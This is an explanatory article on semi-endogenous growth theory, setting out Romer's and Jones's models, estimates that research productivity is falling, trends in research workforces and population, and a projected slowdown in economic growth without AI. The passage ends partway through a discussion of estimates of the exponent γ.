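# The growth of the research workforce and the expected slowdown in economic growth without AI

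## Why economic growth depends on the number of researchers

The economic growth that matters for living standards is growth in output per person. In the United States, output per person has grown about 2 percent a year for some 150 years, which doubles income per person every 35 years. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) puts American income per person at about $1,800 in 1850 and $33,000 when the paper was written.

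A poor country can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that richer countries already use. The most advanced economies have little left to copy, so their growth has to come from new ideas, such as better designs, drugs, software and ways of organising work. Economists call this frontier growth.

Semi-endogenous growth theory, an influential account of economic growth, holds that growth at the technological frontier depends on the number of people looking for new ideas, and in particular on how fast that number grows. The number of researchers has risen steeply for decades and cannot do so forever. If the theory is right, economic growth should slow unless something other than people, such as artificial intelligence, takes on more of the research. The theory rests on one observation about ideas and two short equations, and most of the dispute about it concerns a single exponent.

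### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use of them gets in the way of another's, but a design or a formula is nonrival, because any number of people can use it at once without using it up. This observation comes from Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the work behind his share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics.

Romer's example is a firm that makes computer disk drives. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's text has 2 trillion megabytes, evidently a slip for bytes.) To double its output, the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers. It does not need a new design, because both factories can use the same one. If the engineers had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed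 a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make, two factories and 200 workers would produce 6 million megabytes a year. The firm would have doubled every input and tripled its output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

Unlike ideas, skills and equipment have to be provided separately for each person. Training a second person to add takes as much work as training the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die. Jones (2019) points out in *Paul Romer* that a million workers need a million computers to become more productive, whereas the code for the first spreadsheet could help any number of them. Income per person therefore depends on the amount of capital *per person* but on the *total* stock of ideas. When the population grows, the existing machines have to be shared among more people, but everyone can still use the existing ideas, and there are more people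 to find new ones.

### The two equations

Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out the simplest version of the theory:

Y = A^σ × L

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

In the first equation, Y is output, L is the number of people who make goods and services, and A is the stock of ideas. The exponent σ (sigma) sets how much ideas matter for production. If σ = 1, one percent more ideas raises each worker's output by one percent. L has no exponent because twice as many workers with the same ideas make twice as many goods, as in the disk-drive factory. Jones leaves out capital, which would lengthen the algebra without changing the result.

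The second equation is the idea production function, where R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If λ is 0.5 because many researchers work on the same result, doubling their number speeds up discovery by only 41 percent.

The disputed exponent, β (beta), measures how fast proportional improvements get harder to find as ideas accumulate. If β = 3 and λ = 1, then each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers (2³) to keep the stock growing at the same percentage rate.

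A positive β means that a one percent improvement gets harder as the stock of ideas grows. This can be true even if old ideas help new researchers, because one percent of a large stock is more than one percent of a small one. When β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help each researcher add more to the stock, but not enough to keep the percentage gain from falling. At β = 1, each researcher adds the same absolute amount whatever the size of the stock. Above 1, even absolute gains get harder. (Some papers write the same equation with φ, phi, where φ = 1 − β.) β also need not be constant. Jones compares research to a diamond mine, in which rich veins can alternate with poor ones and the diamonds may eventually run out.

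### From researchers to growth

The long-run growth rate takes a few lines to derive. Suppose a fixed share of the population does research and everyone else makes goods. Dividing the first equation by the population then leaves income per person proportional to A^σ, so

growth of income per person = σ × growth of A.

For growth to be steady, the right-hand side of the idea production function has to stay constant. Growth in the number of researchers pushes it up, at λ times the rate at which they multiply. The accumulation of ideas pulls it down, at β times the rate at which ideas grow. The two cancel when

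λ × growth of R = β × growth of A, or growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R.

The economy tends towards this balance from either side. If ideas grow faster than that, they also get harder to find faster than researchers multiply, and growth falls; if they grow more slowly, it rises. Putting the two results together gives

growth of income per person = (λσ/β) × growth of R = γ × growth of R.

A one percent increase in the number of researchers raises long-run income per person by γ (gamma) percent, where γ = λσ/β. The share of people who do research can rise for a while, but it cannot pass 100 percent, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow no faster than the population. If both grow at rate n, long-run growth in income per person is γn.

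With λ and σ both set to 1, Jones takes β to be roughly 3 for the American economy, an estimate from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors. That makes γ one third, so income per person grows 1 percent a year if the number of researchers grows 3 percent a year, and 0.33 percent if it grows 1 percent.

If the number of researchers stays constant, economic growth gradually falls toward zero. Discoveries continue and income keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. Starting from 1 percent, the equations give growth of 0.5 percent after about 33 years and 0.25 percent after 100. By then, income per person is about 59 percent higher than at the start, whereas a century of 1 percent growth would have raised it by about 170 percent.

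A one-off increase in the number of researchers raises growth only temporarily. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year and income per person by 1 percent. If the number of researchers doubles overnight and then continues to grow by 3 percent a year, income growth jumps to 2 percent. But ideas now accumulate faster, so new ones become harder to find sooner, and growth falls back towards 1 percent. By Jones's formula for the transition, half of the extra growth is gone after about 14 years. Growth eventually returns to its earlier rate, but income per person ends up about 26 percent higher than it would otherwise have been (the cube root of 2 is 1.26), ignoring the goods that the new researchers no longer make.

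Economists call this a level effect, meaning a permanent gain in income from a temporary gain in growth. A growth effect would raise the growth rate permanently. The two are distinct in theory but can be hard to tell apart in practice, because the length of the transition depends heavily on β. With β at 0.2 instead of 3, the same calculation gives a half-life of 203 years, so nobody living through the transition could tell which effect it was.

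Jones argues that better researchers can substitute for more researchers only up to a point. If each year of schooling makes a researcher about 5 percent more productive, then twenty years of schooling multiplies research effort by a fixed amount, which is another level effect. For quality to keep growing, people would have to learn in proportion to what the previous generation knew, so that a child whose parents had twice the skills would learn twice as much in each hour of school. Jones finds essentially no evidence of this kind of learning.

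### Could a fixed number of researchers be enough?

Romer's 1990 equation has β = 0, so the growth of ideas depends only on research effort. A constant number of researchers then sustains constant growth indefinitely. Doubling their number (with λ = 1) permanently doubles the growth rate, so a subsidy that draws people into research raises long-run growth. Theories of this kind are called fully endogenous because the growth rate comes entirely from choices made inside the economy. Jones's version is only semi-endogenous, because its long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which research subsidies do not change.

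Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the equation partly because it made the algebra easy and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He said that whether they were diminishing was an empirical question.

Five years later, *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995) tested this prediction. The number of scientists and engineers working in research and development in the United States had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s, and Japan's had more than tripled between 1965 and 1987. If β were zero, growth should have risen several-fold too. Jones compared the counts with growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital and an imperfect measure of the stock of ideas. TFP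 growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it had fallen in France and Japan. Growth in American income per person also showed no clear rise over a longer period. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of income per person for 1880 to 1929 predicted the 1987 level to within about 5 percent. A companion paper, *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995), proposed the modified Romer model on which the semi-endogenous equations are based.

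Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto and Alwyn Young accepted the facts but disputed the conclusion, defending full endogeneity. Each argued that research might be as productive as ever within any one product, but that a larger economy spreads it over more products. Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who noticed in the 1930s how many different inventions serve the same purpose. A book of the time, for example, listed 18 radically different methods of contraception. A bigger market supports more such variety. Consumers gain from the choice, but each method needs its own researchers to improve it. If the number of products grows in step with the population, the number of researchers per product stays constant, and so does the growth rate, however many researchers there are in total.

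The theories differ most over what happens when researcher numbers stop growing.

| | Semi-endogenous (β = 3) | Fully endogenous, Romer's version (β = 0) | Fully endogenous, with growing product variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population and researchers constant | Growth fades towards zero | Steady growth | Steady growth |
| Population and researchers both grow steadily | Steady growth | Growth accelerates without limit | Steady growth |
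| Share of people in research doubles once | Higher income, same long-run growth | Permanently faster growth | Permanently faster growth |

*Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (Ha and Howitt, 2006) made the best empirical case for Schumpeterian growth theory, in which productivity growth depends on the share of output spent on research. In the United States, that share stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent from 1957 to 2000 and, like productivity growth, showed no trend. The growth rate of the research workforce had fallen by more than two-thirds since 1953, yet the slowdown predicted by Jones's semi-endogenous theory had not come. This was a fair criticism of his theory at the time. However, the paper's data end in 2000, and American productivity growth has been slower since about 2003. The slowdown could have other causes, so it doesn't prove Jones right, but it greatly weakens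 the claim that his prediction failed.

The other weakness of the product-variety reply is that it requires the number of products to grow at exactly the same rate as the population. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, lets these rates differ. If the number of products grows more slowly, the number of researchers per product rises and growth accelerates, which is the problem the reply was meant to solve. If it grows faster, the number of researchers per product falls, improvement within each product fades, and the remaining growth is again proportional to population growth. The reply also needs β to be zero within each product line, which can be checked. Jones (2023), in *How I Work and Other Random Points*, gives this as the reason for his 2020 study with Bloom, which examined individual technologies and found that improvements were getting harder there too.

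Young objected that in Jones's model, long-run growth stops unless something outside the model keeps the research effort expanding. This is correct, but whether it is a flaw depends on whether one assumes that long-run growth is guaranteed.

### Whose researchers count

This theory does not apply to individual countries, because ideas cross borders. If it did, the formula γn would imply that Ghana grows faster than China whenever its population grows faster, and Germany would be richer than Luxembourg because it has more people to invent things. As Jones notes, Luxembourg and Singapore do not rely only on ideas from their own researchers. A small country with a shrinking population can keep growing at the frontier rate for as long as the shared stock of ideas keeps growing.

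So R has to cover the researchers of all the leading economies together, and n is the growth of the population they come from. The 1995 objection still applies to this combined total, since, as Jones noted, researcher numbers had trended upwards in France, Germany, Japan and the United States. But the total is harder to measure. A country that is still catching up may employ many researchers who mostly adapt what others have found, and Jones leaves open how much of the growth in German, Japanese or Chinese research to count. Official statistics also rarely include people who start new kinds of firms, though this is arguably research.

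## How fast the research workforce has grown, and what it has produced

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated β in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by measuring research productivity, the growth rate of something that research improves, such as TFP or crop yields, divided by the number of researchers trying to improve it. If β were zero, research productivity would stay constant. They found that it was falling in the economy as a whole, in nearly every technology they examined and in most companies.

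### Counting effective researchers

Bloom and his co-authors measure the research workforce by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly skilled workers, rather than by counting people. They call the result the effective number of researchers. A company that spends $10 million on research in a year when skilled workers earn an average of $100,000 has 100 effective researchers.

A headcount would leave out the laboratories and computers that researchers need, and it would treat all researchers as equally able. Spending includes the equipment and counts a scientist who earns twice the average as two. But spending alone would overstate the growth of research because pay rises over time. If a research budget and salaries both double, the budget buys no more research than before.

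For the whole economy, they use spending on "intellectual property products" from the American national accounts. Most of this is research and development (R&D), but it also includes software, books, music and films. They divide this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The measure leaves out foreign research, but they argue that including it would not change the basic result.

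### Research effort since the 1930s

According to an earlier version of the study (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth fell by nearly half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or a little over 5 percent a year. Most of that fall came from the rise in research effort, which would have reduced research productivity 23-fold even if TFP growth had not declined.

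At that rate, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the United States would have to double its research effort as often to keep growth constant. Its effort grew 4.3 percent a year, doubling about every 16 years.

Research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but it rose slightly in the 1990s, when TFP growth temporarily recovered. The 13-year halving time depends on how fast ideas grow. In the semi-endogenous model, research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of ideas, so it falls more slowly when growth is slower.

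The same relationship gives a β of a little over 3, which is the rate at which research productivity fell (about 5 percent a year) divided by the rate at which TFP grew (about 1.5 percent a year). This assumes that researchers do not duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). If λ were 0.5, the same data would give a β about half as large, but the predicted long-run growth rate would be the same because it depends on the ratio of λ to β.

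### Moore's law

Computer chips make a good test because their improvement is easy to measure. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, growing about 35 percent a year. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the effort behind this growth by adding up research spending at companies such as Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments.

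Research effort on chip density rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If β were zero, the growth rate of chip density would also have risen 18-fold, to more than 600 percent a year. It stayed at about 35 percent, so each doubling took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity fell 6.8 percent a year, halving every 10 years.

Research productivity thus fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet β is much lower for chips. Dividing 7 percent by 35 percent gives a β of 0.2. Each doubling of density therefore takes only about 15 percent more research than the last, but over more than 20 doublings, that compounds to a roughly 18-fold increase. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept expanding their research because so many industries wanted better chips.

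### Crops, medicine and companies

Crop yields also rose steadily, by about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009. The research behind them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop, according to an article in the magazine Asterisk. The table gives the estimates from the 2017 version of the study. Its last column, calculated from β, shows how many times as much research is needed to keep the same percentage growth once yields, density or productivity have doubled.

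| | Change in research productivity per year | β | Research needed after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 147 times |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 14 to 79 times |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 13 to 111 times |
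| Cotton, 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 6 times |
| Listed companies, over three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 | 2 to 3.5 times |

The crops have ranges because there are two measures of the relevant research. The often-quoted values of 6 to 7 for corn and soybeans come from only one measure. For cotton, research productivity even rises under one of the two. These estimates are much better evidence for a positive β than for any particular value.

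In medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares the number of new drugs with research spending, and falls in mortality with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. New drugs per unit of research fell 3.5 percent a year between 1970 and 2015. For heart disease, research productivity fell 3.7 percent a year when research is measured by publications and 7.2 percent when it is measured by trials. For cancer as a whole, the declines were 0.6 and 5.7 percent a year. In some cancer research, productivity rose until the mid-1980s before it fell.

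The company data are broader but less reliable. Research productivity was measured by comparing the research spending of American listed companies since 1980 with their growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker. On average, it fell about 9 percent a year, so a company needed about 15 times as much research as 30 years earlier for the same growth. But sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas, and companies tend to grow more slowly as they mature. Results also varied widely. Research productivity rose in 22 percent of the 1,712 companies in the largest sales sample and was roughly constant in only 3 percent.

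Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research as a whole could still be as productive as ever if all the extra researchers were improving existing products while a constant number invented new kinds of product at a constant rate. They think this unlikely, since it is hard to see why none of the extra researchers would go into inventing new kinds of product, which would be the more productive work. They also mention that established firms may be doing more "defensive" research, which protects their market position without adding much to growth.

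### Is constant percentage growth a fair benchmark?

The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, a short comment on an early draft, found it odd to treat exponential growth as the norm. By his count, chips had become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, while the draft put the increase in researchers at 25-fold. He was not surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density took 25 times as many people as the first doubling. In absolute terms, each researcher was adding more than a million times as much density as before. In a second comment, *Should-Read* (DeLong 2017), he added that innovations naturally improve well-being less once people are richer.

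DeLong is right about the word "harder", and "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" nearly concedes the point, saying that in some ways a more accurate title would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But exponential growth is what matters for future living standards, because people in rich countries are used to growth of 2 percent a year.

Absolute gains have also become harder to achieve across the economy as a whole. TFP growth of 1.5 percent a year roughly triples productivity between the 1930s and the 2000s. If the percentage gain per researcher fell 41-fold over that time, the absolute gain fell about 14-fold, which is consistent with β above 1. DeLong's objection holds for chips, where β is far below 1, and partly holds for the listed companies, where β is close to 1.

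### Fewer ideas, or less growth from each idea?

A more serious problem is that Bloom and his co-authors never observe ideas directly but infer them from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a fall in research productivity. Asterisk gives the example of better seeds that farmers do not buy. Yields would stagnate even though the research had succeeded.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore ask separately whether research still produces as many ideas and whether ideas still produce as much growth. They used patents to measure ideas, and matched American patents to Census Bureau records of almost all private employers from 1977 to 2021. Earlier work had relied heavily on listed companies, whose share of patents had fallen from 63 percent to 55 percent by the 2010s.

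They measured research inputs by R&D spending where surveys recorded it. Because the surveys are skewed towards large manufacturers, they also used payroll at research laboratories, payroll at professional and management offices, and total payroll. To measure output, they counted all patents granted, the citations those patents received from other firms, and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

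Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose over the period. According to Asterisk, a 2025 version of the study put the rise at about 50 percent for the average firm. The results varied too much to be sure of an increase, but there was enough evidence to rule out a large fall. Breakthrough patents per dollar tripled. Fort and colleagues also compared each firm with itself over time, and found that a firm that spent 10 percent more on research obtained about 2.6 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 percent more by the 2010s. After accounting for research inputs, they found a statistically significant decline common to all firms in only 2 of 18 tests.

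To answer the second half of the question, they compared growth in each firm's stock of patents with growth in its sales per worker over five years. The link was positive in most periods and did not weaken. The growth that patents could not explain fell, especially after 2002.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms keep some inventions secret, many patents are worth little, and the willingness to patent changes over time. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that American patent applications were flat until the mid-1980s and then grew more than sixfold by 2015. A study that starts in 1977 includes that whole increase, some of which may come from firms patenting more of what they invent. In the 1990s, economists looking at earlier decades saw that patents per researcher had fallen and took this as evidence that ideas were getting harder to find.

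The citation and breakthrough counts partly address this worry, as does the steady link with growth, which should have weakened if firms were filing ever more trivial patents. But that link is between percentages. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 more to expand its stock by 10 percent, and a firm with 1,000 needs 100 more. Steady percentage growth therefore requires more and more patents, even if each is as easy to obtain as before. Rising patents per researcher are thus compatible with a β between 0 and 1 if each patent adds a fixed absolute amount to knowledge, but they are much harder to reconcile with a β of 3.

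Fort and colleagues also object that economists can fit almost any combination of growth and research effort by choosing a suitable β, which is a good reason to distrust the exact values. If weaker competition or heavier regulation has held growth back, the calculation wrongly attributes the effect to ideas becoming harder to find and makes β too large. Asterisk favours this kind of explanation, citing research by Ryan Decker and colleagues in which less productive American firms gained market share from more productive ones.

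Such explanations may account for the recent slowdown, but they are less able to explain why growth never accelerated. In Fort's own data, research inputs have tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat. If β were zero, growth should have tripled as well, so other forces would have had to cancel all of the increase. Since the 1930s, they would have had to cancel a 23-fold increase. Fort and her co-authors also allow that the unexplained decline may partly come from firms learning less from each other's ideas, which would itself be a weakening of the process Romer described.

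The finding that steady growth has required more and more research therefore still holds. The claim that researchers have become worse at finding ideas is much less certain, and so is the value of 3 for β.

### Researcher numbers have been growing more slowly

Jones measures the research workforce using headcounts, adjusted for part-time work, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the United States, the number of researchers grew 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 but 2.1 percent a year between 2003 and 2018. Across the OECD, annual growth in the number of researchers slowed from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. With China and Russia included, it slowed only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent.

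More recent headcounts show no further slowdown. In June 2026, the OECD reported that researchers had risen from 0.8 to 1.1 percent of employment in the average member country between 2015 and 2024. Their share grew about 3.6 percent a year, or at least 2.4 percent allowing for rounding, and their number grew faster if total employment also grew. This average gives small countries the same weight as the United States, but the OECD found the same trends in weighted averages where it could calculate them.

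Spending looks weaker. The OECD's March 2026 indicators put growth in members' R&D spending at 2.6 percent after inflation in both 2023 and 2024. In 2024 it was 3.4 percent in the United States and only 0.4 percent in the European Union. Research spending has stayed at 2.7 percent of the OECD's GDP since 2020. If skilled pay rises in line with output per worker, a constant share of GDP means the number of effective researchers grows only as fast as employment, which in most rich countries is well below 2.8 percent a year. So on the measure Bloom and his co-authors use, the slowdown has probably continued since 2020, even though the headcount has kept rising.

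### How much Chinese research should count

China could make up for slower growth elsewhere, but its contribution is hard to measure. At market exchange rates, China spent about half as much on R&D as the United States in 2024, up from 8 percent in 2004. After adjusting for lower Chinese prices, the OECD puts China's spending at between 90 and 102 percent of the US level, depending on the price comparison it uses. Those comparisons cover the prices of everything in GDP, and nobody has a good price comparison for research alone.

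Counting all R&D staff instead of only researchers would make China's workforce look about 60 percent larger relative to a typical rich country's. According to the OECD, researchers make up 42 percent of R&D staff in China, against an average of 68 percent in the OECD and the European Union. The rest are technicians and support staff.

Jones concentrates on the American and OECD figures because, even with a perfect count of researchers, it would be unclear how much weight to give research that helps a country catch up. Chinese research probably deserves more weight than it once did, because Chinese firms have moved closer to the frontier. If so, China's contribution to frontier research has grown faster than its number of researchers.

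At full weight, though, China and Russia together raise the growth rate for 2003 to 2018 only from 2.8 to 3.0 percent. The slowdown looks mild in the combined figures mainly because the earlier growth rate is lower. That rate is measured from 1991 instead of 1981, and it includes the years when Russia's research workforce was shrinking after the Soviet Union collapsed.

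## Why growth is projected to slow without AI

In semi-endogenous theory, long-run growth in income per person is γn, or about 0.3 percent a year if γ is one third and the population growth rate, n, is 1 percent a year. Yet American income per person has grown about 2 percent a year since 1950. Jones explains the difference by attributing more than 80 percent of past growth to changes that cannot go on forever, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research.

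### Where the 2 percent came from

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 | People can spend only so much of their lives in school |
| More people in work | 0.2 | The employed share of the population cannot pass 100 percent |
| Better allocation of talent and resources | 0.3 | The gains end once everything is in its best use |
| Rising research intensity | 0.7 | The share of workers in research cannot pass 100 percent |
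| Population growth | 0.3 | It lasts as long as the population grows |

Americans had about 4 years of schooling on average in 1900 and about 13 by the end of the century, a gain of slightly under a year per decade. An extra year of school typically raises a worker's productivity by 5 to 7 percent, so education added roughly 0.5 percentage points a year to growth. The employed share of the population rose from about 55 to 62 percent, as more women took paid jobs. Capital has no row of its own because it grew in step with output.

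That leaves 1.3 points for total factor productivity, which rises when people find new ideas but also when workers and capital move to where they are more productive. Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst, Jones and Peter Klenow estimated in 2019 that falling discrimination against women and Black Americans added 0.3 points a year to growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010, because more people ended up in work that suited their talents. Other researchers found that American manufacturing came to allocate resources less efficiently, although at least two-thirds of the apparent decline may be measurement error. Jones attributes 0.3 points to better allocation but stresses how uncertain the figure is.

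The remaining 1.0 point comes from new ideas. With γ at one third and the labour force growing 1 percent a year, population growth accounts for 0.33 points. Jones attributes the other 0.67 points to rising research intensity. He infers from the assumed γ that research intensity grew 2 percent a year, rather than measuring its growth.

He calls the calculation "back-of-the-envelope". It follows the method of his 2002 paper, which covered 1953 to 1993, and of a 2014 update with John Fernald that ran to 2007. Neither paper accounted for better allocation.

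### How long the temporary sources can last

Schooling has already levelled off. Since the 1990s, about 85 percent of young Americans have finished high school and about a third have completed a four-year college degree. People born in the 1970s received almost 14 years of education, and later generations seem to be getting slightly less. The workforce's average schooling can still rise a little as older, less educated workers retire.

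Research intensity is much further from its limit. Researchers make up only about 1.1 percent of employment in the average OECD country, and if that share grew 2 percent a year, it would take 110 years to reach 10 percent. So the accounting shows that the rise must end at some point, but not that it will end soon. Research budgets are a more immediate constraint because they have stopped rising as a share of GDP.

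Better-educated researchers cannot replace extra researchers forever, because each generation would have to learn in proportion to what the previous one knew. Jones adds that if people learned this way, countries with more schooling would grow permanently faster than others, and growth would have sped up as schooling spread during the twentieth century, but neither happened.

### How quickly growth would fall

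Education, employment and better allocation raise income directly, so growth falls from 2 percent to 1 percent as soon as they stop improving. Part of this slowdown may already have happened, since schooling levelled off in the 1990s and American productivity growth has been slower since about 2003.

The contribution from ideas fades more gradually. If idea growth starts at g₀ and is heading for g*, the time it takes to get halfway there is

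half-life = 1/(β × g*) × ln((g₀ + g*)/g₀)

Jones calculates half-lives for an economy in which idea growth settles at 1 percent a year:

| β | Starting from 2 percent | Starting from 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 years | 112 years |
| 1 | 41 years | 22 years |
| 3 | 14 years | 7 years |
| 5 | 8 years | 4 years |

With β at 3 and λ at 1, growth settles at 1 percent only if the number of researchers keeps growing 3 percent a year, so these figures do not describe the projected slowdown. Suppose instead that research intensity stops rising today and the number of researchers then grows only as fast as the population, at 1 percent a year. Idea growth then falls from 1 percent toward 0.33 percent. The formula gives a half-life of about 29 years for this decline, at which point growth is 0.67 percent. Growth is 0.56 percent after 50 years and 0.44 percent after 100.

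This timing depends on how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5 and β is halved to match, growth still slows toward 0.33 percent, but takes 58 years to get halfway there.

So far, growth in the research workforce has slowed much less than this scenario assumes. If the workforce kept growing at the American and OECD rates since 2003, the theory implies that long-run economic growth would fall by about a third. With γ at one third, ideas would still add 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points to annual growth.

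### If the population shrinks

With a constant number of researchers, growth fades towards zero but income keeps rising without limit. A shrinking research workforce has a more drastic effect, as Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, showed. If the number of researchers falls at a constant rate η (eta), the stock of ideas can never pass a ceiling:

highest possible A = A₀ × (1 + β × g₀/(λ × η))^(1/β)

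A₀ is today's stock of ideas. Suppose idea growth starts at 1 percent, β is 3, λ is 1, and the number of researchers falls 1 percent a year. The expression in brackets equals 4, and its cube root is 1.59, so the stock of ideas never rises more than 59 percent above today's.

Living standards reach a ceiling because a shrinking workforce can do only a finite amount of research. A workforce that shrinks 1 percent a year will do as much research in its whole future as today's workforce would do in 100 years if it stayed the same size. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

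With β = 2 and λ = 0.75, values that also fit the evidence, the ceiling is about 90 percent above today's level. Under fully endogenous growth theory, where β = 0, it is about 170 percent above. There is therefore a ceiling whichever side is right about whether ideas get harder to find, though its height depends on the answer.

In the first example, ideas get halfway to the ceiling in about 49 years. The paper gives 85 to 133 years, but those figures fit a decline of 0.5 percent a year. The table applies the same equations to the next century with other rates of growth in the research workforce. Every row starts from 1 percent idea growth, with β = 3 and λ = 1.

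| Yearly change in researchers | Idea growth after 50 years | Idea growth after 100 years | Income gain from ideas after 100 years | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 170% | Growth stays at 1% |
| +1% | 0.56% | 0.44% | 83% | Growth settles at 0.33% |
| 0 | 0.40% | 0.25% | 59% | Growth fades, income has no limit |
| −1% | 0.28% | 0.13% | 43% | Income stops rising at 59% above today's |

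In the very long run, whether the population grows or shrinks is decisive for economic growth. Within a century, most of the slowdown comes from the research workforce no longer growing 3 percent a year. Going from slow growth to slow decline has a smaller effect.

Jones says his results are not a forecast. Death rates could fall far enough to offset low fertility, or groups that have many children could become a larger share of the population. On the other hand, his equations assume that no knowledge is ever lost. If some were lost each year, living standards would eventually decline.

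### What the population projections show

The assumption of 1 percent population growth already looks too high. The UN Population Division's latest projections, *World Population Prospects 2024*, put the chance that the world's population will peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. The UN expects the population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. Average growth until the peak would be roughly 0.4 percent a year, which, with γ at one third, would support income growth of only about 0.13 percent a year.

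Women worldwide have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and more than half of all countries are below 2.1, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute. Many of the countries that do the most research have already passed their peak population. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* lists China, Germany, Japan and Russia among 63 countries and areas whose combined population the UN expects to fall 14 percent in thirty years, or about 0.5 percent a year. The US population is expected to grow until at least 2054, but American fertility has fallen to a record low of 1.6 births per woman (Chamie 2026, *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States*), below the 1.8 used in Jones's papers.

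The UN's projections may be too high. In an August 2026 paper, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that world fertility has probably already fallen below the replacement rate, which they put at about 2.2 because child mortality is higher in poor countries. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056 (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026). In recent data, 37 countries recorded 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), lists slow growth as a main economic consequence.

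The shortfall in births is good evidence that the UN has overestimated recent births. The 2056 peak is less certain because it depends on fertility decades from now. In any case, lower fertility takes about 25 years to affect the research workforce, since most people who will start research careers before 2050 have already been born.

### People who could be doing research

The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, or one or two in every thousand. Their number could therefore grow for a long time even if the population did not. The United States, Western Europe and Japan, which long did most of the world's research, have about 1 billion people between them, while China and India each have more than that.

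Jones suggests that the number of researchers could rise three- to sevenfold as the rest of the world develops. With γ at one third, income per person would eventually be 44 to 91 percent higher (the cube roots of 3 and 7 are 1.44 and 1.91). If half of that gain came within a century, it would add about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

Women are another large source of talent. They made up less than 3 percent of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12 percent in 2016, according to research by Jean-Félix Brouillette that Jones cites. Brouillette estimates that removing the barriers women face could raise annual American growth by up to 0.3 percentage points over the next century. Other research finds that children are much more likely to become inventors if they grow up around people with inventive careers. Girls, children of some races and children from poor neighbourhoods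 have less of this exposure, even when they do as well in maths as other children.

The most favourable of these estimates, plus the 0.3 points from population growth, come to about 1 point of growth a year. That would match the contribution of ideas since 1950 and could postpone the slowdown in idea growth by a century. It would not replace the other point of growth, which came from education, employment and better allocation. The gains in these estimates would also be level effects, since they come from further increases in research intensity.

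China's part of the opportunity is shrinking. AP's *World population is projected to grow* reports that the UN expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100. China's research workforce has also grown a great deal, so some of the threefold rise has already happened.

### How firm is the figure of 0.3 percent?

The most questionable number in the calculation is γ. Studies that compare regions find values much higher than one third. A study of European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 estimates γ at between 0.7 and 1.3, and one that used the resettlement of East Germans in West Germany after the Second World War estimates it at 0.89. If these estimates applied to the whole economy, 1 percent population growth would sustain income growth of about 0.7 to 1.3 percent.

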